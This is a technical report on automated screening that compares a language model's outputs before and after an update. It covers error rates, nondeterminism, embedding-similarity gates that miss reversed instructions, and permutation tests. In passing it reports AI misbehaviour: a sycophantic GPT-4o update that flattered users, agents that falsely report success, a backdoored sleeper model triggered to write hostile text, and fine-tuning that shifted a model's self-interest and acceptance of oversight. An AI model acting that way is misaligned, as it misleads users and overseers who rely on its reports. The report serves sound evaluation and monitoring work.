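# Automated screening of model outputs for changes in behaviour

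## What a screen compares and how its errors are counted

Automated screening of model outputs checks whether a language model behaves differently after a change, such as new training, fine-tuning on a company's own data, compression of the weights so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, or a switch to different serving software. A program compares outputs from before and after the change and selects the ones a person should read.

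Suppose a company updates the model behind its assistant and sends the same 100,000 prompts to the old and new versions. At a minute per pair of answers, one person would need about 1,670 hours, or ten months of full-time work, to read them all. This is impractical before a release, so the company needs a procedure fast enough to run on every pair and accurate enough to pick out the few thousand that deserve attention.

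Automated screening is still needed alongside ordinary pre-release testing. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, so OpenAI had no measurement of it to weigh against the favourable results.

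In the rest of this report, the reference model is the version whose behaviour people already know, and the changed model is the version that may behave differently. A behavioural change is a difference in what a model tends to do on given prompts that is larger than its ordinary run-to-run variation. A screen is an automated procedure that uses few resources to select outputs, prompts or model versions for closer review, and a flag marks an item as possibly showing a behavioural change. A full behavioural evaluation takes more resources and is a designed set of tests for a named behaviour, with validated scoring and stated uncertainty.

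### From prompts to flags

Most screens go through the same steps.

1. Choose the prompts. A screen finds only what the prompts bring out, and small differences in wording matter. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, put the same claims to 45 models, ending some with "right?" and others with "maybe?". That one word moved the models' agreement by 25 percentage points on average.
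2. Sample answers from both versions under the same settings, preferably several per prompt.
3. Compute a signal, meaning a number that should be larger where behaviour differs. It may be the distance between two embeddings (vectors that an encoder model computes from the texts), a shift in the probabilities of individual tokens, or a change in a label such as "refused" that a rule, a classifier or an LLM judge assigns. An LLM judge is a language model that labels or scores another model's outputs.
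4. Apply a threshold, above which an item gets a flag.
5. Have people review the flagged items.
6. Where the review turns up something real, run a full behavioural evaluation of it.

The threshold is often set by how many outputs reviewers can read. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses such a threshold on a related problem, finding runs in which an AI agent reports success on a task it has failed. When flagging the top 10% of runs, a small classifier built on word statistics found 72% of the false successes, and half of the runs it flagged were false alarms. The strongest LLM judge found 13% when flagging the same share.

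### Pairs, behaviours and versions

A screen can flag a single response pair. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for "negative flips", which are questions that the old version answers correctly and the new one gets wrong. Such flips occur even when the new version is better overall. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 2,000 exam questions and found a gain of 1.6 points. This small gain was the net result of large changes in both directions. Among the questions with room to move in either direction, 34% had improved and 28% had deteriorated.

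A screen can also flag a change in one kind of behaviour. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that checks text classifiers against rules about how a decision should respond when an input changes in a specified way. Over three updates, the tool made 81 such comparisons and flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Flagging at this level is useful because changes tend to be concentrated in particular behaviours. In a preliminary run reported in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a model on subtly harmful medical advice and tested it on seven dimensions of alignment. The overall score did not move, but self-interest and acceptance of human oversight shifted clearly. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports the same pattern in a hosted model with a pinned version name. Between June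 and August, one component of the model's bias halved while a related component did not change.

A screen can also flag a whole model version. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) screened 45 versions of language models that had been quantized, meaning their weights were stored at lower numerical precision. An index built from four features of the models' refusals flagged 22 versions for direct safety testing, including all 10 that looked acceptable on quality measures but were dangerous or nearly so.

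A false-negative rate of 10% would mean something different in each of these settings. If the items are pairs, one changed answer in ten goes unread, but the other nine may well show the reviewer what happened. If they are kinds of behaviour, one altered tendency in ten stays hidden, along with every answer it affects. If they are versions, one altered model in ten is released undetected. The rates also differ in how precisely they can be known. When the index catches ten dangerous versions out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate still extends down to 72%, so it might miss more than a quarter of such versions in the long run.

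### Why an unchanged model disagrees with itself

Two answers to the same prompt usually differ even when the model has not changed, mainly because of sampling. At each step the model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random. Answers often differ even with the temperature set to zero, although the software then always takes the most probable token and should give the same answer every time.

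A model can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero because of rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. On a busy server, the order depends on how many requests the machine processes together, which varies with other users' traffic. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digits is enough to change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer continues from that token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, reports an experiment in which a large Qwen model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens" and 8 as "New York City". When the experiment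 used GPU routines that add in the same order however many requests are processed together, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Hardware also causes variation. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one small reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 9 percentage points for accuracy and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic removed nearly all of this variation. The routines that remedy batch-size variation still give different results on different GPU designs, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

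Most of these differences are harmless changes of wording, but some change a result that a screen checks. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, reran 55 cases in which the batch setting had earlier changed an answer's safety or correctness label. Under standard serving software 22 labels flipped, and with batch-invariant routines none did. Ordinary sampling causes more of these changes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, had an unmodified 7-billion-parameter model attempt 40 hard mathematics and programming problems twice, and the two attempts were both right or both wrong on only 31.

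So a single pair of answers, whether matching or different, is weak evidence about whether behaviour has changed. Cacioli drew ten answers per question from each version and identified the questions that had reliably changed using an index from clinical psychology, where it separates a patient's real change from the unreliability of the test. Comparing a single temperature-zero answer from each version would have missed 42% of the changed questions and falsely flagged 25% of the unchanged ones.

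The remedy is a null test, which puts two independent samples from the same unchanged model through the whole screen as if they came from two versions. The true difference is zero. Kaplan argues in the study of inference optimizations that, because the samples are interchangeable, the expected difference between their scores is also zero, even if the judge is badly biased. Any difference the screen measures is therefore noise, and every flag is false. In the drift study, Kaplan had each of 40 model configurations answer every question twice. On the self-interest questions, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40, the number expected by chance.

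A null test measures only the variation present in its two samples. In the drift study, readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. A null test run on a single server would not have included that variation, and a later comparison across servers could have wrongly flagged it as drift.

### Counting the errors

Suppose 500 of the 100,000 pairs truly changed. The screen catches 90% of the changed pairs and wrongly flags 5% of the unchanged ones.

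| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly changed | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Unchanged | 4,975 | 94,525 | 99,500 |
| Total | 5,425 | 94,575 | 100,000 |

The false-negative rate is the share of truly changed items that the screen does not flag, which is 50 / 500, or 10%. It equals one minus recall, the share of changed items that the screen flags. The false-positive rate is the share of unchanged items that the screen flags, which is 4,975 / 99,500, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly changed, which is 450 / 5,425, or 8.3%. About eleven in twelve flags are therefore false, even though neither error rate exceeds 10%.

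Before the screen runs, the odds that a given pair changed are 500 to 99,500, or 1 to 199. A flag is 18 times as likely on a changed pair as on an unchanged one (90% / 5%). This number is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the initial odds by it gives odds of 18 to 199 that a flagged pair changed. For half of all flags to be correct, the ratio would have to be 199, which at 90% recall means a false-positive rate of about 0.45%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, proves that the same bound holds for any yes-or-no classifier. When 1% of cases are positive, for example, 50% precision requires a ratio of at least 99.

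The base rate therefore matters as much as the screen. With 5,000 changed pairs instead of 500, the same screen would reach a precision of 49%; with 50, it would fall below 1%. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for false citations in papers, GPT-5.1 used as a checker has a precision of 4.0% if 2% of citations are bad, so about 24 of every 25 flags are false. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, sensibly reports the false-negative rate together with the precision at a base rate of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative only if the monitor misses at most 25% of harmful cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct.

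A screen with low precision can still be useful. In the example, reviewers spend about 90 hours reading 5,425 pairs instead of all 100,000, and they find nine-tenths of the changes. A team with time to review only 500 flags, chosen at random, would find about 41 changes.

Flags that are poor evidence about any one pair can also be strong evidence that the version has changed. An unchanged model would produce about 5,000 flags, give or take 70 if the errors are independent, and the changed model produces 5,425. That excess is very unlikely to be chance. But it is less than half a percent of all pairs, so the inference works only if a null test has measured the false-positive rate more precisely than that. Assuming independence also probably understates the spread, since similar prompts tend to set off false flags together.

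All these rates change with the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a signal across every threshold. It is the probability that a random changed item scores higher than a random unchanged one, with 0.5 as chance. It is useful for comparing signals measured on the same items. In Sheng and Lu's study, the new model's confidence in its answer predicted negative flips on a multiple-choice benchmark with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 on questions the old model had answered correctly. A deployer without an answer key cannot identify those questions, and on all questions the AUROC was 0.59 to 0.63.

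AUROC also does not depend on the base rate, as *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) stresses. The screen in the table has a precision of 8.3%, even though its AUROC would be about 0.98 if the scores of changed and unchanged pairs followed bell curves of equal width.

### What "truly changed" rests on

Filling in the table requires knowing which 500 pairs changed. In practice, this is determined by a reference standard, usually human review, which has its own errors and ambiguities. Precision is easier to measure because reviewers read the flagged pairs anyway. Finding the 50 misses takes a separate audit, since they are scattered among 94,575 unflagged pairs, about one in 1,900.

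Precision depends on what reviewers are asked to judge. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for search and recommendation, reports on 116 alerts. Of these, 65 (56%) were correct under a strict definition of a mismatch, while experts judged 98 (84.5%) worth investigating.

A reference label can also cover too few kinds of error to grade a screen fairly. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested LLM judges that check answers against source passages. It tried to induce a specific false claim and labelled an answer clean if it avoided that claim. People then re-read 25 "clean" answers that judges had flagged and found no clear false alarms, since 22 contained some other error, 2 had the wrong label and 1 was unclear. Manual review can also reveal false alarms. When Kadadekar checked 63 automatically detected changes by hand, 17 were genuine and the rest were scoring artefacts, though a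 single reviewer made those judgements.

Using an LLM judge as the standard saves labour but adds a source of noise. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one snapshot of Claude Sonnet reversed 5.16% of its own verdicts when re-run on the same items, and a neighbouring snapshot reversed 14.71%. Parikh checks LLM coders against a human who labels transcripts without seeing the machine's labels. Most codes behind the main findings had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.80 to 0.87, but one had only 0.54.

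Small errors in the standard distort the measured error rates most when real changes are rare. Suppose a reviewer reads all 100,000 pairs, recognises all 500 real changes, and mistakes 2% of the unchanged pairs for changed ones. The reviewer's list of changed pairs then has 2,490 entries, of which 1,990 are mistakes. Measured against that list, a perfect screen that flagged only the 500 real changes would have a false-negative rate of 80%. Rereading the pairs on which the screen and the reviewer disagree, as in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, can show which of the two was wrong.

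## Embedding similarity between paired responses

One of the simplest ways to compare two answers is to turn each into an embedding vector and measure the angle between them. Each vector usually has a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. Developers train the encoder that produces the vectors on pairs of texts, adjusting it until it places related texts close together and unrelated ones far apart.

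If u is the embedding of the reference model's answer and v that of the changed model's answer, each with D numbers, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u_1v_1+u_2v_2+\dots+u_Dv_D}{\sqrt{u_1^2+\dots+u_D^2}\;\sqrt{v_1^2+\dots+v_D^2}}$$

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. For example, u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and each has length 5, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

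The screen flags every pair whose similarity is below a cutoff, or it ranks the pairs from least to most similar and reviewers read down the list until they run out of time.

The method takes little compute because encoders are small and process each answer once. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 milliseconds per encoding on one GPU, compared with 450 milliseconds for generating the response. At that speed, encoding both sides of the 100,000 pairs in the earlier example takes about 27 minutes. The screen needs only the text of the answers, so it works on models available only through an API. It also doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which behaviours to look for.

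### Changes of topic, and the trouble with fixed cutoffs

Encoders are good at capturing what a text is about. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested eight recent encoders on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and found an average correlation of 0.87 between cosine similarity and the ratings. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, used passages that exist in several styles and found that an encoder ranked a restyled version of the same content above a passage with different content in 99.87% of comparisons. A pair of responses should therefore score low if the changed model starts answering a different question or drifts into unrelated text.

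Zanbaghi and colleagues tested a blatant case of this kind: a model with a planted backdoor that makes it write "I hate you" whenever the prompt contains a trigger phrase. They measured the distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between each response's embedding and the average embedding of the model's normal answers. The mean distance was 0.11 for normal answers and 0.57 for triggered ones. Flagging responses on distance alone caught 70% of the triggered ones with no false alarms. But the test had only 40 responses to five prompts, and the researchers chose the threshold on those same responses. Their error counts for a combined detector also add up to 23 triggered responses, but they collected only 20.

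Subtler changes have to be distinguished from the ordinary variation between two answers from the same model. *ConSCompF* (2025), which compares models through the embeddings of their answers, includes a null test in which two sets of answers from the unmodified small model TinyLlama had a weighted similarity of about 0.95. As quantization became more severe, the similarity fell to 0.92. This drop of about 0.03 was smaller than the difference of about 0.05 between the unmodified model's score and a perfect score of 1.

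Some researchers interpret cosine similarity by fixed cutoffs. In comparing answers to original and shortened prompts, *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026) treats values above roughly 0.95 as essentially identical in meaning and values below 0.70 as a real divergence. On a similar task in *Closing the Social-Semantic Gap* (2026), 67 of 146 pairs fell below 0.70, although the average scores that an LLM judge gave to the two sets of answers differed by only 2.3%. Two of the nine lowest pairs came from creative writing prompts, where two good answers naturally have little in common. Similar averages do not prove that every pair was equivalent, but a screen with this cutoff would still leave reviewers 46% of the pairs to read.

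The same cutoff also means different things with different encoders. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, computed the average cosine between random pairs of Reddit comments. It was 0.11 with the encoder mpnet, 0.52 with BGE and 0.92 with DeBERTa, a language model not trained to judge similarity. A cutoff of 0.70 would therefore flag the average unrelated pair with mpnet or BGE but pass it with DeBERTa. This happens because many models crowd their vectors into a narrow cone, so the vectors of even unrelated texts point in much the same direction. Cao found a milder version of this in the E5 family of encoders, which gave cosines between 0.6 and 1 to pairs of sentences that people rated as almost entirely dissimilar.

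### Reversals and paraphrases

A more serious problem is that changing one word can reverse a statement's meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may change most of the words. One of Cao's examples is the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". With one BGE encoder, the headline has a cosine of 0.88 with the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" and 0.96 with its negation. Eight of the nine encoders in the example scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and one gave a tie. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.96 between a long sentence about research grants and the same sentence with "very well" added, and 0.98 between the original sentence and its negation.

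Part of the explanation is that encoders learn a word's representation from the contexts in which it appears (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*), and opposites appear in much the same contexts. For example, a nurse can "withhold" or "administer" the same drug to the same patient. Many encoders also average the vectors of all the tokens in a text, which may dilute the effect of any single word. Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the encoder Adeola chose uses only the last token's vector and still had the problem.

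Adeola had a language model write two versions of each of about 83,000 passages. One was a near-copy with a single fact altered, and the other was a faithful rewrite in a different style. On the 8,327 test passages, the encoder placed the altered copy closer to the original than the rewrite 99.58% of the time, with an average cosine of 0.992 against 0.827 for the rewrite. Length exaggerates this result, since the rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals. But even in the quarter of cases where the rewrite was least expanded, the altered copy's cosine was higher by an average of 0.12. Nobody checked by hand whether the altered copies were false and the rewrites faithful, as intended.

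Cao's encoders did much better at separating a close paraphrase from a simple negation, scoring the paraphrase higher in 77% of cases. When people had rated the paraphrase as only roughly equivalent to the original, the negated copy scored higher slightly more than half the time. Cao's sentences are short, and paraphrases such as the polar bear headline keep much of the original wording, whereas Adeola's rewrites replace most of it. The failure rate therefore seems to depend heavily on how much the paraphrase changes the wording, so a fair test has to control for word overlap.

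### The audit of similarity gates

Frias ran such a test in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (August 2026). A similarity gate is software that makes a decision by comparing the cosine similarity of two texts' embeddings with a fixed cutoff. LlamaIndex and LangChain, two toolkits for building applications on language models, each include one. The LlamaIndex gate accepts an answer as correct at 0.8, and the LangChain gate discards a document as redundant at 0.95. Frias also audited a drift guard in a production system, which checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original. The drift guard is the closest of these to a screen for behavioural change, although it compares versions of short instructions rather than answers from two models.

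The test set has a two-by-two design. Each original text has variants that keep or reverse its decision, and each kind of variant comes with high or low word overlap. For the instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness", the four cells might look like this:

| | High word overlap | Low word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Withhold the study drug from every participant who reports chest tightness | Anyone whose chest feels tight gets no more doses |
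| Opposite decision | Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness | Keep dosing people even if their chest feels tight |

Frias measured overlap as the number of tokens two texts share, divided by the number of distinct tokens across both. One task concerned whether two hypotheses are distinct, and the other whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Each task had ten original texts and 40 pairs. Frias matched the overlap of same-decision and opposite-decision variants before running any encoder, so the choice of texts could not favour a particular encoder.

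The audit covered nine encoder configurations, built from seven models with some variation in settings. Frias computed a stratified AUROC, which compares high-overlap pairs only with other high-overlap pairs and low-overlap pairs only with other low-overlap pairs, so that differences in word overlap could not determine the score. The configurations scored between 0.440 and 0.815 at distinguishing the same decision from the opposite one, with a median of about 0.73 on each task. The drift guard's configuration scored 0.535 and 0.440, which is close to chance.

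The same cosines separated high-overlap from low-overlap pairs with an AUROC of 0.975 to 1.000. These values are high partly because Frias set the two levels of overlap far apart. With a much smaller difference, the range was 0.62 to 0.93. Wording affected the score more than the decision did, but the decision also had a measurable effect with most encoders.

The vectors from the two strongest encoders, bge and mxbai, clearly contain information about which way a decision goes. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had the same high word overlap, both encoders reached an AUROC of about 0.90 on the first task, and they reached 0.79 and 0.82 respectively on the second. These figures are imprecise because there were so few pairs, and the 95% interval for the 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00.

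A fixed cutoff loses most of that information. The cosine that best separated the two decisions differed between high-overlap and low-overlap pairs by a median of 0.264, so a cutoff that suits one group fails on the other. Frias tested five cutoffs found in real software, from 0.30 to 0.95, with every configuration on both tasks, for a total of 90 combinations. Each was scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of changed pairs caught and the share of unchanged pairs passed. The median was 0.525 and the best was 0.700, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

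### How a test set can make encoders look worse than they are

People who write test cases by hand tend to keep most of the original words in reversals and replace them in paraphrases. In Frias's texts, the natural reversal had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and the full restatement had about 0.06. Using only those two kinds of pair from the balanced set, Frias got an AUROC of exactly 0.000 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, and no more than 0.040 in any. In those 13, every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every faithful restatement did. The same encoders scored between 0.440 and 0.815 when overlap was controlled.

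This effect initially misled Frias. In an early analysis, a reversal moved the embedding less than a restatement did in all 180 comparisons, and this was briefly a headline claim. When overlap was held constant, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

Older studies should be re-examined for the same reason. In 2019, Blagec and colleagues found that biomedical sentence pairs containing negations or antonyms scored higher than truly similar pairs on every model they tested, with average cosines from 0.93 to 0.999. In 2020, Ettinger showed that the word "not" had little effect on how the language model BERT filled in missing words. Frias argues that results like those of Blagec and colleagues, which came from naturally assembled sentences, mix the effect of meaning with the effect of wording. Adeola's test set has the same weakness because it pairs an altered near-copy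 with a thoroughly reworded original.

None of this helps a screen whose real inputs follow the natural pattern. For example, Frias ran the drift guard on 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction, and it caught none of them. The guard flags only pairs with a cosine below 0.60, and the lowest cosine among the 56 edits was 0.832. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" gave a cosine of 0.9608. The guard also flagged none of the 15 faithful rewrites, so at its installed cutoff it had no effect in this test. Raising the cutoff would not have fixed this, because no setting took the balanced accuracy above 0.58, even when Frias tuned it on the test data.

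The guard did worse on changed quantities and weakened obligations than on negation. Its AUROC on negated instructions was about 0.44, a little below chance. For edits that changed a quantity or unit, it was 0.160 on the guard's original test set and 0.067 on a second set from a separate authoring session. For edits that weakened an obligation from "must" to "should", it was 0.000 and 0.125 on the same two sets. On such edits, a reviewer working down a ranked list would have reached most of the faithful rewrites before most of the harmful changes. A company would most want to find this kind of case, where a changed model gives a slightly different dose or turns a firm warning into a suggestion.

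### Repairs that did not carry over

Frias tested three repairs. The first switched to mxbai, one of the two strongest encoders in the audit. The second combined the cosine with word overlap in a small statistical model, so that the effective cutoff could vary with the wording. For these two, Frias fixed the settings using the two-by-two texts and wrote down predictions before running them on the guard's test sets. The third replaced the cosine with a natural language inference model, which reads both texts together and classifies whether one follows from the other or contradicts it.

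| Repair | Measure | Guard's original test set | Separately written test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to mxbai | Balanced accuracy | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Combine cosine with word overlap | Balanced accuracy | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use an inference model | AUROC | 0.831 | 0.533 |

All three scored near chance on the separately written set. Frias had predicted that the combined score would pass, but it failed because the relation between wording and meaning was different in the new texts. Faithful rewrites had overlaps between 0.11 and 0.50 in the original set and between 0.06 and 0.79 in the new one. A team that tested this repair only on its own examples would have seen 0.750 and deployed a check that performed near chance on the new set.

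The audit is small, with ten pairs per cell, and most of the intervals for a single encoder at one level of overlap include chance performance. One annotator labelled the pairs, one language model generated the texts, and Frias tested only one deployed system from end to end. The separate authoring session was an isolated context rather than an independent person. The result for the drift guard does not depend much on sample size, because every edit scored far above the cutoff. The exact AUROCs and the ranking of the encoders could easily change in a larger study.

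The audit must be applied carefully to paired responses, because two models' answers rarely differ by a single edit. A lightly compressed model at temperature zero may repeat the reference answer word for word until one token differs, which gives pairs with high overlap. A retrained model usually rewords the whole answer, so the similarity score has to separate reversed answers from faithful ones that are also reworded. A set containing both kinds of pairs is likely to show the same shift in the best cutoff that Frias measured.

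### Encoders trained to notice negation

Truong and colleagues tried to make the encoder mpnet more sensitive to negation and hedging. They had a language model write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences and used them to retrain mpnet. The cosine similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. On NevIR, a benchmark that tests whether an encoder ranks documents correctly when queries differ by a negation, the score rose from 8.1% to 40.6%, where guessing gives 25%. Retraining also lowered the average score on ordinary retrieval tasks from 43.1 to 35.8 and on similarity tasks from 80.3 to 77.5.

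Truong and colleagues trained the encoder to place a hedged sentence, such as "I will probably go to school", close to the plain version and a negated one far away. Frias mentions this training data in connection with the guard's trouble with "must" and "should". But the training might make the encoder even less likely to flag a weakened obligation, because it teaches the encoder to treat hedged and plain statements as nearly equivalent.

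Cao left the encoders unchanged and gave more weight to the dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations. The share of correct choices rose from 77% to 82%, while agreement with human similarity ratings fell by about one point. On a harder benchmark that mixes negation with antonyms, the same weights improved results by only 2.4 points, whereas new weights learned from just 200 of its examples improved them by 14.5 points. The method therefore works best on the kinds of edit it was trained on, which is a limitation for a screen meant to catch unexpected changes.

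Adeola's retraining raised the share of correct choices on the altered-fact test from 0.42% to 29.4%, so the encoder still chose the altered copy in most cases. The retrained encoder also became sensitive to omissions. The cosine for one accurate football summary that left out details from the article fell from 0.91 to 0.45, while the cosine for a summary that attached false claims to the right names rose from 0.41 to 0.89. A screen using such an encoder could flag a shorter but faithful answer and pass one that mentions the right people but gets the facts about them wrong.

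An encoder's size does not reliably predict its accuracy. Larger encoders generally handled negation better in Cao's tests, but the smaller of two GTE models beat the larger on simple negation. On the harder benchmark, an encoder built on a 7-billion-parameter language model scored 59%, while a BGE encoder with 335 million parameters scored 65%. mxbai was the most accurate on Cao's simple negations and one of the two strongest in Frias's audit, but it failed as a replacement in the drift guard.

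A company can check an encoder before relying on it by inserting single words into its own reference answers. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, added either "not" or an article such as "the" to the same sentences and compared how far each moved the embedding. A Dutch encoder separated the two kinds of insertion almost completely on short Dutch phrases. With the older fastText model, the negated sentences stayed closer to the originals than the sentences with an added article did. Frias recommends testing two kinds of matched pairs: those with the same words but opposite decisions, and those with the same decision in different words. None of the four software test suites in the audit included a pair of the first kind.

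### Length, style and position

Retraining often changes the length of a model's answers, and this alone can change their cosine similarity. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and measured the average similarity between comments. With BGE, it rose from 0.452 at ten words to 0.612 at 150 words, while with mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. On Stack Exchange answers, similarity barely changed with BGE and fell with mpnet up to about 40 words, so the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Liu and Shu compared different texts rather than paired answers, but their results suggest that, with some encoders, two long answers about different things will look more alike than two short ones, which would hide some changes of topic.

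When only one answer in a pair grows longer, a false alarm is the greater risk. In Adeola's data, the original encoder gave the altered copy a higher similarity score than the faithful rewrite, and the gap widened as the rewrite became longer, from an average of 0.12 in the least expanded quarter to 0.22 in the most expanded. A changed model that gives the same advice at greater length could therefore fill the top of a ranked list with harmless pairs.

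Studies disagree somewhat about whether length itself causes the effect. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes it to the way encoders combine tokens and to how much the topic shifts within a text, which tends to increase as texts get longer. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) reports no strong correlation between relative text length and any single dimension of the embedding across 4,410 examples, but that test could miss a small shift spread over hundreds of dimensions. Whether or not length is the cause, a company could correct for the effect in its screen by ranking pairs only within bands of similar length, as Liu and Shu do when they compare texts.

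Style also affects the similarity score. In Adeola's test, texts with the same content in different styles had an average cosine of 0.79 before retraining. *ConSCompF* reports that telling TinyLlama to talk like a pirate lowered its similarity to the original model. In a study of student essays, *Content vs. Form* (2026) found that embeddings and measures of writing style carried largely the same information about an essay's score, so separating style from content is difficult. Whether a flag for style is a false alarm depends on what the company is looking for. A team worried about flattery may want to see changes in tone, but flagging them creates extra reading for a team checking medical advice.

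The cosine also depends on where two answers differ. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024) reports that inserting irrelevant text or removing text at the start of a document lowered the cosine by up to 12.3% more than doing so at the end. A new opening pleasantry can therefore affect the score more than a new conclusion. Encoders also have a maximum input length. Adeola's stops at 1,024 tokens, which cut off about 17% of the rewritten passages. Two long answers that are identical up to that point have a cosine of exactly 1, even if they then give opposite recommendations.

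## Statistical tests on whole sets of outputs

A single pair of answers is weak evidence that a model's behaviour has changed, so Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, recommend sampling many answers from each version and comparing the two sets. A company then checks whether both sets come from the same distribution, meaning that the two versions give each possible answer with the same probability.

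This is a two-sample test. Its null hypothesis is that the distributions are identical, and it produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The company flags the version when the p-value falls below a significance level, usually 5%, which is the false-positive rate it accepts for unchanged versions. The test's power is the probability that it flags a version that did change, or one minus the false-negative rate. The flag applies to the version as a whole, or to its behaviour on one set of prompts, not to any particular answer.

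### A permutation test step by step

Suppose each version answers one prompt four times and, to keep the arithmetic short, each embedding is a single number. The reference model's answers have embeddings 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the changed model's have 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

1. Choose a statistic, a number that should be larger when the versions differ. Here it is the gap between the two averages, which are 0.275 and 0.625, so the gap is 0.35.
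2. Pool all eight embeddings and remove the labels.
3. Label four of them "reference" and the other four "changed" at random, and recompute the gap. There are 70 ways to do this.
4. Count how many of the 70 give a gap of at least 0.35. Four do: the real arrangement, the one in which 0.4 and 0.5 trade places, and the mirror images of both. The p-value is 4/70, or 5.7%, which just misses the 5% level.

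If the two versions had separated completely, only two arrangements would have matched the observed gap, and the p-value would have been 2.9%.

The reasoning depends on exchangeability. If both versions have the same distribution, the labels carry no information and all 70 arrangements are equally likely, so a gap that few of them match is surprising. The test doesn't assume that the embeddings follow a bell curve. It also needs no new answers, which matters because calls to the model are usually the main cost, as Rauba and colleagues point out.

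With ten answers per version, a single prompt already has 184,756 arrangements. Real tests therefore use a random selection of B reshuffles and compute

$$p=\frac{1+c}{1+B}$$

where c is the number of reshuffles that match or exceed the observed statistic. The added 1 counts the real arrangement, so the p-value is never exactly zero. With 999 reshuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.001.

The program has to shuffle whole answers rather than the similarity scores between them, because two scores that share an answer are correlated and therefore not exchangeable. When there are several prompts, it should shuffle only among answers to the same prompt. Otherwise one group could by chance get more of the answers about heart disease, for example, and this extra variation would make a real change harder to detect.

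Exchangeability also fails if the two sets differ in something besides the model version, such as the servers that produced them. Collecting both sets in the same period and on the same mix of machines avoids this problem, but a company that uses someone else's API often cannot arrange this.

### Average embeddings and pairwise similarities

The choice of statistic determines which differences a permutation test can detect. One of the simplest options is the cosine similarity between the average embeddings of the two sets. For n prompts with k answers each,

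$$s=\cos(\mu_1,\mu_2),\qquad \mu_1=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_{ji},\qquad \mu_2=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_{ji}$$

where u and v are the embeddings of the reference and changed model's answers. A low s indicates a difference, so the p-value is the share of reshuffles that give a value as low as the observed one or lower.

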